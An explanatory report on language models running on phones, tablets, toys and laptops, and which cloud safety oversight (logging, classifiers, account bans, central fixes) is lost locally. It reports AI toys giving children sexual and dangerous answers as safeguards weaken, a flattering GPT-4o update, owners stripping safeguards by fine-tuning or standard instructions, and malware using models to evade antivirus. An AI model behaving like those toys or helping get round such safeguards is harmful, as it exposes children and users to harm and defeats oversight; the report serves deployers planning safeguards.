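# Language models on edge devices without cloud monitoring: what safety oversight loses and how to recover part of it

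## How language models run on local devices

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and generates more text in reply. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres. A phone or laptop sends the prompt over the internet and displays the reply. Smaller models can run on the phone or laptop itself, or on a car's computer, a toy or a piece of field equipment. A device near the user that runs the model itself is called an edge device, and a language model that runs on one is called a local model.

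Where a model runs matters a good deal for safety. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it and, if the model has a fault, can replace it for everyone at once. If the same model runs on a tablet in a rural clinic, the company may be unable to do either.

### One prompt, two routes

Suppose a nurse types a question about a drug dose into a tablet app that uses a cloud service. The app encrypts the question and sends it to the provider, the company that runs the model. Whoever operates the network in between can tell that the tablet contacted the provider but can't read the question. The provider's server decrypts the question, adds the provider's own standing instructions, and feeds both to the model. The provider can read the question, store it, link it to the nurse's account, or decline to process it. The model generates its answer on the same server, so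 the provider can inspect, store or block that too. The provider also controls which version of the model the nurse uses and can replace it overnight.

Some cloud services let the provider see less than this. Apple runs its larger models on a server system called Private Cloud Compute, and promises that the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. Apple can still change the models on those servers, so even in a data centre, a provider may be able to change a model without being able to see users' prompts.

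Now suppose the nurse's app uses a local model on an Android device. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for app developers, the app passes the prompt to AICore, the part of Android that runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano. AICore checks the prompt against safety filters, runs the model on the device's chips, checks the answer, and returns it to the app. AICore has no direct internet access and downloads new models through a separate open-source component. It keeps no record of the prompt or the answer after processing them.

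Google made this model and its filters and can replace both, but it never receives the nurse's question. The app handles the question and answer as plain text, so its maker could program it to save them or send them to the maker's own server. Running a model locally keeps text from the model's provider, but not necessarily from others.

People accept the limits of smaller local models for ordinary reasons. Janapa Reddi, in *Generative AI at the Edge*, lists privacy for data such as medical records, reliability where the connection is poor, and speed, since a robot or a pair of augmented-reality glasses can't wait for a distant server. Cost is another reason. Engadget's *How to run a local AI chatbot on your iPhone* compares a one-time payment of at most $5 with $20 a month for ChatGPT's Plus plan. For organizations, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, also point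 to data-protection rules and a wish to depend less on outside providers. Because the text stays on the device, it is more private but also harder to oversee.

### Weights, quantization and builds

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter model has about 3 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they determine how the model behaves afterwards. Whoever controls the weights can change that behaviour, including what the model will decline to do.

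A device normally has to hold a model's weights in its working memory to answer at a tolerable speed, and this limits the size of local models. Makers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB. On a phone with 8 GB of memory, that leaves very little for anything else.

The usual way to fit a language model into a local device's memory is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, often about 4 bits each. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight. For example, if the weight is 0.237 and the step size is 0.05, the software divides 0.237 by 0.05, gets 4.74, and stores 5. When the model runs, the software multiplies 5 by 0.05 and uses 0.25, which is off by 0.013. Nearly all the other weights are also off by small amounts.

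The step sizes need storage too. If each block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit step size, that adds half a bit per weight, making 4.5 bits in all, and 3 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 comes to about 1.7 GB. Real files land close to this. Engadget gives 1.81 GB for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, in one iPhone app. (Meta's model actually has about 3.2 billion weights, which accounts for the difference.)

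Some makers compress their models further. Apple (2025) compressed most of the weights in its 3-billion-parameter phone model to 2 bits each, or about 0.75 GB by the same calculation. Apple included the rounding in training to limit the loss of quality, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to recover lost quality. The compressed model's score fell by about 4.6% on a multilingual maths test and rose by 1.5% on a test of general knowledge. These changes are small, but neither test measures whether the model still declines harmful requests, which compression can also affect.

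In June 2026 Apple described two successors. AFM 3 Core still has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for Apple's most capable devices, has 20 billion, which would take up more than 11 GB at 4.5 bits each. The device keeps all of them in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Janapa Reddi had placed models above 10 billion parameters on server-class hardware, but that limit no longer fully applies to Apple's most capable devices.

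The text itself also takes up memory and computing time, and Huang and colleagues note that both increase steeply as the text gets longer. Local models therefore tend to work on short passages. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer put the on-device limit at about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too few for a long medical history.

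Besides the weights and their quantization, a model's answers depend on the runtime, the prompt template and the settings. The runtime is the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The prompt template is the fixed text placed around the user's words, including any standing instructions from the maker. The settings control things like the maximum length of an answer and how much randomness goes into choosing each word. A build is the exact combination of all five, and changing any of them can change the answers. A supplier's report of having tested "Llama 3.2" is therefore of little use to a reviewer unless the test used the build that is on the devices.

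### Who supplies the model and who can change it

Local models are installed on devices under three arrangements. For oversight, the main difference is who can change the build after a user has the device.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the build | Who controls updates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform model | The maker of the operating system, for many apps to share | The operating system's maker, once the device takes the update | The model built into a new iPhone |
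| Product model | The maker or operator of one app or appliance | That maker or operator, once the device connects | A carmaker's offline voice assistant |
| User-installed model | No managing supplier; the owner downloads a file | The owner | A chatbot on a hobbyist's laptop |

The maker of an app that uses a platform model has little control over which version of the model it runs. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* warns developers that the model changes when a person updates the operating system, and advises them to test their prompts again. The model changed with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and again with iOS 27, released on 14 September (Apple, 2026). The February update also adjusted Apple's guardrails to block harmless content less often, so an operating system update can change safety behaviour too. An Apple engineer said in June that apps had no way to pin a version or find out which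 one they were using.

Google gives developers somewhat more information. Its *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* explains how an app can check which version of Gemini Nano a phone has. For custom prompts, Pixel 9 phones run nano-v2 and Pixel 10 phones run nano-v3. Google still manages the updates. According to its *About Android AICore*, a phone keeps the old model for up to three days after a new one arrives, so that it can switch back at once if the update goes wrong. Google's terms make developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps, so a developer can be responsible for the behaviour of a model that Google replaces on its own schedule. Windows also has a platform model, Phi Silica, which Microsoft announced in 2024 for PCs with a dedicated AI processor.

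With a product model, the product's maker chooses the build, often starting from weights that another company has published. Google's Gemma 4, for example, is available under the open Apache licence, which lets others use and modify it, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). In July 2026 Google released a version for the chip in its Pixel phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that apps can use this version offline for trip planning, smart-home controls and hands-free commands to the phone, so some of these models take actions as well as write text.

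The product's maker must also distribute new versions of the model. App stores can help with this. MSPoweruser's *Here Are Google's Top 3 AI Announcements for Android* describes a Google service that downloads app makers' models, tracks versions and matches each model to the hardware. Limited memory is a harder problem. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that phones have too little memory for many apps to each bring their own model. If so, product models will probably suit machines that do one job, such as a car, a robot or a clinic tablet, better than phones.

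When a user installs a language model on their own device, no one but the user manages it. Engadget's iPhone guide has readers install an app, pick a model from a list, download it, and start typing. The apps it recommends require no login, and their developers say they collect no usage information. The user can write the model's standing instructions. If Meta releases a better Llama model, the old one stays on the phone until the user replaces it.

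The arrangement depends on how a model is deployed, and the same family of weights can be used in all three. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, say that Gemma 4 is the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, Google's newest platform model. App makers can also ship Gemma 4 in their products, and anyone can download it. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven phones that supported Nano 4 in August 2026, all from the Pixel 11 series or Samsung's latest foldables. Part of the release was still a preview in November, when 石井 (2026), in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*, a post on the Japanese site Jetstream, reported that a setting for trying Nano 4 had reached the Pixel 11's developer options. A reviewer who hears that a product "uses Gemma 4" should ask which of the three arrangements it uses.

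### Degrees of connection

Devices that run language models locally differ in how often they connect to a network. Some are always offline, such as a laptop at a remote field station or a toy with no radio. They send nothing out, and they get a new build only if somebody brings it to them. Others connect sometimes, perhaps when a vehicle returns to its depot, so their makers can send updates and receive reports, but late. Many devices are online nearly all the time but send no prompts or answers. Phones with Gemini Nano normally work this way. Their makers can deliver a new model quickly and could also collect telemetry, which is data about a device's own operation, such as crash counts or the model version, without seeing any conversations.

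Whether a model is user-installed or part of a product does not determine how often its device is connected. A user-installed model has no supplier managing it even on a permanently connected laptop, while a product model has one even on a machine that connects once a month.

Many apps also mix local and cloud models. Google offers developers a tool that automatically sends a request to a larger Gemini model in the cloud when Gemini Nano isn't available on the phone. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, an app can use one programming framework for the on-device model and for cloud models like Claude and Gemini, and can switch between models mid-session. One question from the nurse might stay on the tablet and the next might go to a data centre, and the nurse would see no difference on the screen unless the app's maker had chosen to show it. For such an app, it is useful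 to establish where each kind of request goes and under what conditions that changes.

### An invented fleet of clinic tablets

A fleet is all the devices running one maker's or operator's product. A hypothetical example is 5,000 tablets in small clinics, where staff use a local model to summarize notes and look up guidance. The operator ships a product model with 3 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, so the weights take up about 1.7 GB on every tablet. Such a fleet is plausible. Janapa Reddi describes a doctor's assistant that would summarize a patient's history on a tablet during an examination, and cites tests in which compact models, including one with 2.7 billion parameters, did clinical reasoning on smartphones with reasonable accuracy.

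In the hypothetical fleet of 5,000 tablets, each tablet answers 40 prompts a day and connects about once a week. The fleet therefore answers 200,000 prompts a day, or 1.4 million a week, and each tablet answers about 280 between connections. If connections are spread evenly across the week, about 714 tablets connect each day, and the average tablet last connected three and a half days ago. At any moment, the fleet has answered about 700,000 prompts since its tablets last connected (5,000 tablets × 40 prompts × 3.5 days).

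## What a provider can no longer see or do

A cloud provider controls the servers that handle every prompt and answer, and most of its oversight depends on that control. It can keep records, filter requests, compare accounts, ban people, correct the model, investigate complaints and learn from mistakes. When the model moves onto a phone or tablet, some of these abilities disappear and others pass to the maker of the app or the owner of the device. However, if the provider has trained the model to decline harmful requests, the model keeps that training on the device because it is stored in the weights.

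### Logging and review

A server can save each prompt and answer with the account, time and model version. The provider's staff, or another AI model, can then read a sample of conversations, search for a subject, or look up one account after a complaint.

Logs can reveal a lot because people tell chatbots about their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network of accounts that used ChatGPT to run a romance scam against men in Indonesia, very likely from Cambodia. The scammers had ChatGPT translate messages between supervisors and workers, and write daily reports that gave the amount they hoped to take from each victim. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI judged that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it couldn't verify the scammers' own figures, since logs record what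 people typed, which may differ from what they did.

Logs also let a provider follow up a tip. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI investigated an account, likely from Russia, that someone had used to write articles about African politics. If that person had used a local model, Meta could still have removed the Facebook pages that carried the articles, but no AI provider would have had logs to search.

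With a platform model, the maker of the operating system normally has no text to review, although an app maker may have saved some. The operator of a product model can store logs on the device and collect them when the device connects, if the operator built the product to do so. With a user-installed model, any history belongs to the owner.

### Automatic classifiers

No provider has enough staff to read everything, so they use classifiers, which are programs (often small AI models) that sort text or images into categories such as acceptable and harmful. A server can run one classifier on the prompt before it reaches the model and another on the answer before it reaches the user. The provider can set either classifier to block an item or send it to a human reviewer.

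Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses two automatic methods to look for child sexual abuse material in what people upload. Hash-matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. It can find only material that somebody has already identified, so Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for new material. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 and the classifier for 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. (These categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.)

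A phone can run classifiers too, such as AICore's safety filters. The maker of a product model can ship a filter with it, and the owner of a user-installed model can add or remove one. But a filter on a device can only block content, and no one can review or report what it caught unless the device sends data out.

People can also study a local filter more easily. Someone who repeatedly tries to get past a server's filter leaves a record of the attempts and may lose their account, but on their own laptop they can try as often as they like without anyone noticing.

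### Patterns across accounts

Some misuse looks innocent until a provider compares several accounts. OpenAI's February report describes one such case, which the company called "Trolling Stone". OpenAI banned a number of ChatGPT accounts that were producing material about the case of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. The accounts very likely operated from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with further activity probably from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English and the others mostly wrote in Russian, but they were producing text in Argentinian Spanish.

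Some of the accounts wrote short news articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, or translated articles about Rudnev. Other accounts wrote comments on those articles, and various social media profiles then posted the comments. A reader would have seen what looked like a news story and a lively public response to it, but the same operation had produced both.

The network also targeted the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit a rebuttal, which appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Comments from the network then cited it against the magazine. Editing an article and writing a comment are both ordinary chatbot requests, but OpenAI could connect them because it had the prompts and dates from both accounts.

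Some of the evidence didn't require a comparison. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that told each fake account to post 20 times a day, which is suspicious on its own. Facebook also publicly listed the countries from which people managed several of the pages. Those clues could have shown that a campaign existed, but not who edited the rebuttal. The campaign had little effect on social media, where a typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions, though some of its articles appeared on regional news sites.

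If everyone in the network had used platform models or user-installed models, no AI company would have had the text needed to make this comparison. The operator of a product model could compare devices within its own fleet, but only if those devices send back enough information.

Losing the ability to compare accounts also hurts honest users, because comparisons can reveal faults in the model. Suppose the model in the hypothetical fleet of 5,000 clinic tablets confuses milligrams with micrograms in one answer out of every 10,000. The fleet answers 200,000 prompts a day, so it makes this mistake about 20 times daily. But a single tablet answers only 40 prompts a day and makes the mistake about once every 250 days. A nurse who catches it will probably treat it as a one-off. A cloud provider that heard about one case could search its logs for others.

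Even a cloud provider sees only the part of an operation that uses its own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI warned that people may use different AI models for different parts of their work. One user, linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The material also described a much larger effort using thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models. OpenAI learned about those local models only because someone involved also used ChatGPT.

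Some people with something to hide still use cloud models when they could run local ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, likely from China, that had used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI couldn't determine why they had chosen an American cloud service when they could have run Chinese models locally. A provider can't use its records to estimate how many similar groups did switch to local models, because those groups don't appear in them.

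### Suspending users and business customers

A cloud provider bans a user by having its servers reject requests from that user's account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months in the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

These figures show how often a large provider bans accounts, but an eightfold rise in bans doesn't mean that dangerous use rose eightfold. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its consumer or commercial terms and for using Claude from regions where it doesn't offer the service, and it doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. One person may open many accounts, and better detection would raise the total even if nobody behaved differently.

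They also give some idea of how often it makes mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. The previous half-year had 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly in 2026, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The true number of mistaken bans could be higher than 42,000, since some people who lose an account wrongly will open another or go elsewhere instead of appealing.

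A provider can also suspend a business customer. Many companies build products that send prompts to a cloud model on the provider's servers through a software connection called an API. If the provider closes a company's API account, the model stops working in every copy of the product at once.

Local models have no equivalent to quickly suspending a cloud account. The maker of an operating system can remove an app from its store, but copies already installed usually keep working. A company that operates a model built into a product can disable a device the next time it connects, if the company has built in a way to do so. Nobody can suspend the user of a downloaded model, and losing a Claude account has no effect on a model file already on the person's laptop.

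### Correcting faults, investigating incidents and learning from use

A cloud provider that finds a fault can replace the model, change its standing instructions or adjust a filter, and the change applies from the next prompt. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too flattering. With local models, each device has to receive the correction. If the operator of the invented fleet publishes a fix for the dosage mistake and every tablet installs it at its next weekly connection, the tablets will still answer about 700,000 prompts with the old build. At one mistake in 10,000 prompts, they will give about 70 more wrong doses after the fix is published. For a user-installed model, the correction is a new file, and the owner may never hear about it.

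A cloud provider is also better placed to investigate problems after they occur. If a nurse complains about an answer from three weeks ago, the provider can look up the prompt, the answer, the model version and the instructions in force at the time, then run the prompt again. To do this, it must have kept all of these records, and sometimes much more.

The last exchange may not be enough to investigate a complaint, as tests of AI toys show. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven toys in 2026. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, a co-author of the group's report said that the safeguards of one toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, began to weaken after about 20 minutes of conversation, while those of another, the GoLabs AI Panda, lasted 30 to 40 minutes. The Panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on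 didn't restore its safeguards. An investigator who put a child's last question to a Panda with no earlier conversation might get a good answer and conclude that the complaint was wrong.

An investigator examining a local model depends on what the device or app kept. On an Android phone, an app can check which version of the platform model is present, but it can recover an old conversation only if it saved it. The operator of a model built into a product can decide in advance what its devices record. The owner of a user-installed model may have a chat history but no record of the build or settings that produced it.

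Providers also use logs to collect failures from real conversations, add them to their tests, and retrain the model or its filters. This matters because test writers can't think of everything users will type. A clinic's staff, for example, may use local abbreviations for drugs that no tester has seen. Makers of local models can still learn from complaints, outside research and their own tests. Some statistical methods also let them count certain events without collecting conversations, but those counts don't include the text that caused a failure.

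The table sets out what remains under each arrangement.

| Function | Platform model | Product model | User-installed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and review | The operating system's maker normally has no text; an app's maker may save it | The operator can store logs and collect them when devices connect | Only the owner, if the app keeps a history |
| Classifiers | Run on the device; the operating system's maker can update them | The product's maker can ship and update them | Optional, and the owner can remove them |
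| Patterns across accounts | Almost nothing, except within one app that collects text | Possible within one fleet, after devices report | Nothing |
| Suspension | Removal from the app store; installed copies usually keep working | At the next connection, if the operator has built this in | Nothing |
| Central correction | Through updates from the operating system's maker | Through the operator's updates, once devices connect | The owner must replace the file |
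| Reconstruction of incidents | Sometimes the version; text only if the app saved it | Whatever the operator chose to record | Whatever the owner happened to keep |
| Learning from use | Tests, complaints and statistics | The same, plus any logs the operator collects | Outside research and public discussion |

Many entries in the product column are conditional. The operator of a product model can keep a fair amount of oversight, but only if it designs for this before it ships the devices.

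### The suspension of an AI toymaker

In November 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company whose teddy bear, Kumma, had given toy testers sexual and dangerous answers. The bear ran on GPT-4o by default, through OpenAI's API. The PIRG Education Fund published its findings on Kumma and other AI toys on 13 November in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

 The testers were the group's own researchers, who talked to the toys as a child might.

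With GPT-4o, the teddy bear Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked which would be the most fun to explore. Owners could choose which AI powered the bear, and OpenAI had no control over the model from the French company Mistral. In tests with that model, the bear explained where to find knives, pills and matches, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

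OpenAI acted quickly. PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November, a day after the findings came out, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman, in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), that the company monitors the developers who use its API. But the timing suggests that OpenAI acted because of PIRG's tests, not because its own monitoring had caught the bear.

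FoloToy resumed sales of Kumma the same month as the suspension, after what it described as a full week of review. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore found two newer OpenAI models among the choices offered to owners, though neither OpenAI nor FoloToy would confirm that OpenAI had restored access. PIRG found improvements when it tested the bear again in 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

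Suppose FoloToy had put a small language model inside the bear. PIRG's researchers could still have found the same kind of problem, since they only needed a bear to talk to. But if the company that supplied the model had then ended FoloToy's licence, the bears already sold would have kept talking. FoloToy could have sent them a new model if they connected to the internet. (In reality, FoloToy delivered its new safety rules through its cloud system.) If the bears had no connection, FoloToy would have had to recall them or ask parents to stop using them.

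Shops could have stopped selling the remaining bears. After PIRG's 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys it had flagged, KERO reported. Amazon also requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, although the children's advocacy group Fairplay said a few toys had slipped through. Shops can remove listings and require approval wherever the model runs, but they can't switch off toys they have already sold.

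### Cloud services that nobody monitors

A cloud service doesn't always provide all seven kinds of oversight. Some providers offer business customers no-retention terms, which means they don't store prompts and answers after handling a request. The provider may still run a classifier while the request is on its servers, but it can't read the conversation later, compare it with earlier ones, or use it to investigate a complaint.

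Apple's Private Cloud Compute hides requests even from Apple, so for logging and review it is much closer to a model running on a phone than to an ordinary cloud service. However, Apple can still correct the model for everyone at once.

Providers may not monitor thoroughly even where they can. A 2026 report from PIRG, which Futurism covered, suggested that leading AI companies do little to police how paying developers use their models, so toymakers can put models intended only for adults into children's products. A provider may also apply different checks to different ways of accessing the same model. For example, Anthropic's statement about hash-matching and classifiers for uploaded images covers its first-party services.

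A deployer choosing between cloud and local models should therefore ask what the cloud provider would do under the offered contract. If a clinic's contract would forbid the provider from keeping prompts, the clinic loses very little logging and review by moving to local tablets. It would still lose the ability to have problems corrected and a stolen tablet cut off immediately.

### What users gain

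People have good reasons to want conversations with a model to be private. A nurse may need to describe a patient's illness, and a teenager may want to ask something they wouldn't ask a parent. If the provider never receives the text, its employees can't read it, thieves can't steal it from the provider's servers, and the provider can't hand it over to a government. Anthropic handles legal requests that may include the content of conversations, and any company that stores conversations may have to do the same.

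The case for privacy is especially strong with toys. PIRG's Teresa Murray told Veltman that AI toys may collect children's voices, names, dates of birth, likes and dislikes, and the names of their favourite friends. One of Murray's co-authors told KERO that several companies typically receive what a child says to one of these toys, and that they may store it. A toy that processed everything locally would not need to send any of this.

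Users of local models also can't lose access because of a provider's mistake. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. Those bans were presumably a nuisance for most people, but a clinic that relied on its account could have lost its assistant during a working day.

A scammer gets the same privacy as a nurse, and no technical setting withholds it from only the scammer. Users also get this privacy only if their text stays on the device, which is hard for them to check. Miko, which makes a children's robot, told Veltman that the robot processes all visual data locally and never sends it to the cloud. A parent can't confirm that by looking at the robot, but can see whether the physical shutter over its camera is closed.

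## Deciding what may run without central supervision

Changing or withdrawing a model that is already on thousands of devices is slow and sometimes impossible, so a deployer should decide beforehand what the model may do there. This is easiest to do one function at a time. A clinic tablet might summarize notes and answer questions about doses, and perhaps only one of these functions is safe to run locally. For each function, the deployer works out whom the safeguards must withstand, rates the function on five points, and chooses one of four outcomes: run it locally, run it locally with limits, send some requests to a supervised service, or do not deploy it.

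### Whom the safeguards must withstand

Local safeguards can work well against accidental errors, because no one is trying to get around them. For example, a nurse may ask about a dose and get a wrong answer because the model confuses two units. If testers find this fault, the operator can add a check that compares each dose with a stored table. The check should remain about as effective as it was in testing, provided that staff keep asking similar questions.

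A user confined to the product's interface, such as a teenager trying to get a rude answer out of a car's voice assistant, can type or speak to the model but can't reach its files. The user can't remove the model's training, the filters or the maker's instructions, but can keep trying to get past them. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. If a cloud provider bans the account after ten attempts, the user has about a 10% chance of getting through before the ban (1 − 0.99^10). With 100 attempts on an offline device, the chance is about 63%. People also learn from their failures, so the real figure could be higher. Local safeguards are still worth having, but the deployer should assume that a determined user will eventually get a bad answer, and consider how bad it could be.

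Local safeguards can't constrain an owner who controls the weights. The owner can delete the filter and the standing instructions, and can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) so that it is less likely to decline harmful requests. Adding another local check doesn't help, because the owner can remove that too. A maker can lock a device so that its owner can't reach the weights, and the safeguards then constrain the owner for as long as the lock holds, but this achieves little if anyone can download the same weights elsewhere.

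In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to govern a model while people use it, such as identifying customers, limiting how many requests they make, filtering answers and shutting a deployment down. Fifteen have what Ansari calls a commercial substrate, meaning at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production. The exceptions include cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.

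This is less encouraging for local models than it sounds. The ratings come from the cloud services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and Ansari treats local deployment as a gap in their coverage. They also hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside the model, though controls outside it can survive. (The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.)

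Some of the fifteen safeguards, such as limits on each customer's requests, normally rely on a server between the user and the model. Others, such as filtering answers, can run on the device. A clinic operator who wants the safeguards to work can keep a fair number of these. When a user installs the model, the user is also the deployer, so there may be no separate operator to keep the safeguards working.

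### What happens to models that nobody supervises

Most evidence about unsupervised models comes from Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine. Some owners change that setting, or install Ollama in a way that changes it, and leave the model open to anyone on the internet without a password. Researchers can find and count these servers.

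*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that were exposed at some point during 293 days of scanning. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China. More than 48% advertised that they could call tools, which means that the model can run code or operate other software. At least 201 servers, about one in 870, used a standard set of instructions to remove a model's safeguards. SentinelLABS could count only the instructions that servers disclosed, and owners can also remove safeguards in other ways.

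Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for exposed servers daily for a year, with a few gaps. They found 152,137 internet addresses over the year, but only 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last, in February 2026. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. The totals in both studies are therefore much higher than the number of servers open at once.

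Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners installed security fixes. They picked five known flaws in Ollama and tracked the servers running versions older than the fix. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of these servers had updated by the end of the study, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Some owners of the missing servers may have updated them and moved them to new addresses. Even so, the most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

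Many of these machines aren't edge devices. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, while SentinelLABS found 32% of the servers it studied on telecom and residential networks. Owners who leave a server open may also be more careless than most, and a laptop running Ollama in the ordinary way doesn't show up in a scan. The studies therefore don't show how most people use local models. But they suggest that owners often leave software unchanged when no supplier manages it, so a safety plan that relies on owners to install corrections by hand will probably fail.

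There is less evidence about deliberate misuse. Google found experimental malware, PROMPTFLUX, that queried Gemini for help avoiding antivirus software. The version Google examined couldn't yet break into a victim's device or network. PROMPTFLUX relied on Google's cloud model, and Google disabled the assets behind the malware.

Another program, PromptLock, used a local model instead. According to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, it ran gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, to generate parts of a ransomware attack. Because the model ran locally, OpenAI would have had no account to close. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that researchers at New York University built PromptLock to test whether such an attack was possible, and that the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. PromptLock is good evidence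 that malware can use a local model, but it doesn't show that criminals commonly do this.

### Whether small models add much harm

One argument for worrying less about small local models is that people who want to do harm already have better tools. A scammer can use a free cloud chatbot, a larger downloadable model, or no AI at all. On this view, the concern is marginal harm, the extra harm that happens because a particular model is available, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a clinic tablet would add almost none.

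Some recent evidence fits this view. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026) reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who experienced cyber incidents after the launch of Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model than any tablet can run. If Fable 5 caused no visible rise, a tablet model presumably wouldn't either. However, three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals doesn't measure attacks on hospitals or companies. Fable 5 also runs in the cloud under Anthropic's supervision, which may be partly why little changed.

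Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

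Judging each model only against what is already available can also miss harm that accumulates. Every new release raises the baseline, so a series of models could each add a little harm without any one of them seeming harmful enough to stop. Nobody can take a release back, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the misuse risk from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities as persistent and irreversible.

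The largest open-weight models already have dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is much stronger than any model a clinic tablet can run, but that did not reduce the risk to Firefox users.

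The marginal-harm argument is also about misuse, so it doesn't justify accepting a model's unintended errors. A nurse who gets a wrong dose from a model on a tablet would probably have found the right one in a printed guide. The argument doesn't apply much to children either, since a four-year-old can't easily find on the web what a poorly designed toy might explain.

I think the argument is sound for the common decision of whether to deploy a model whose weights are already free to download. Putting those weights on 5,000 clinic tablets gives someone who steals a tablet almost no new ability to do harm. The argument is much weaker for a company deciding whether to publish a more capable model for the first time.

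### How far consumer hardware trails the best models

The capability of local models also changes quickly. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, published its newest estimate for consumer hardware in August 2025. It estimated that models small enough to fit on one top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests.

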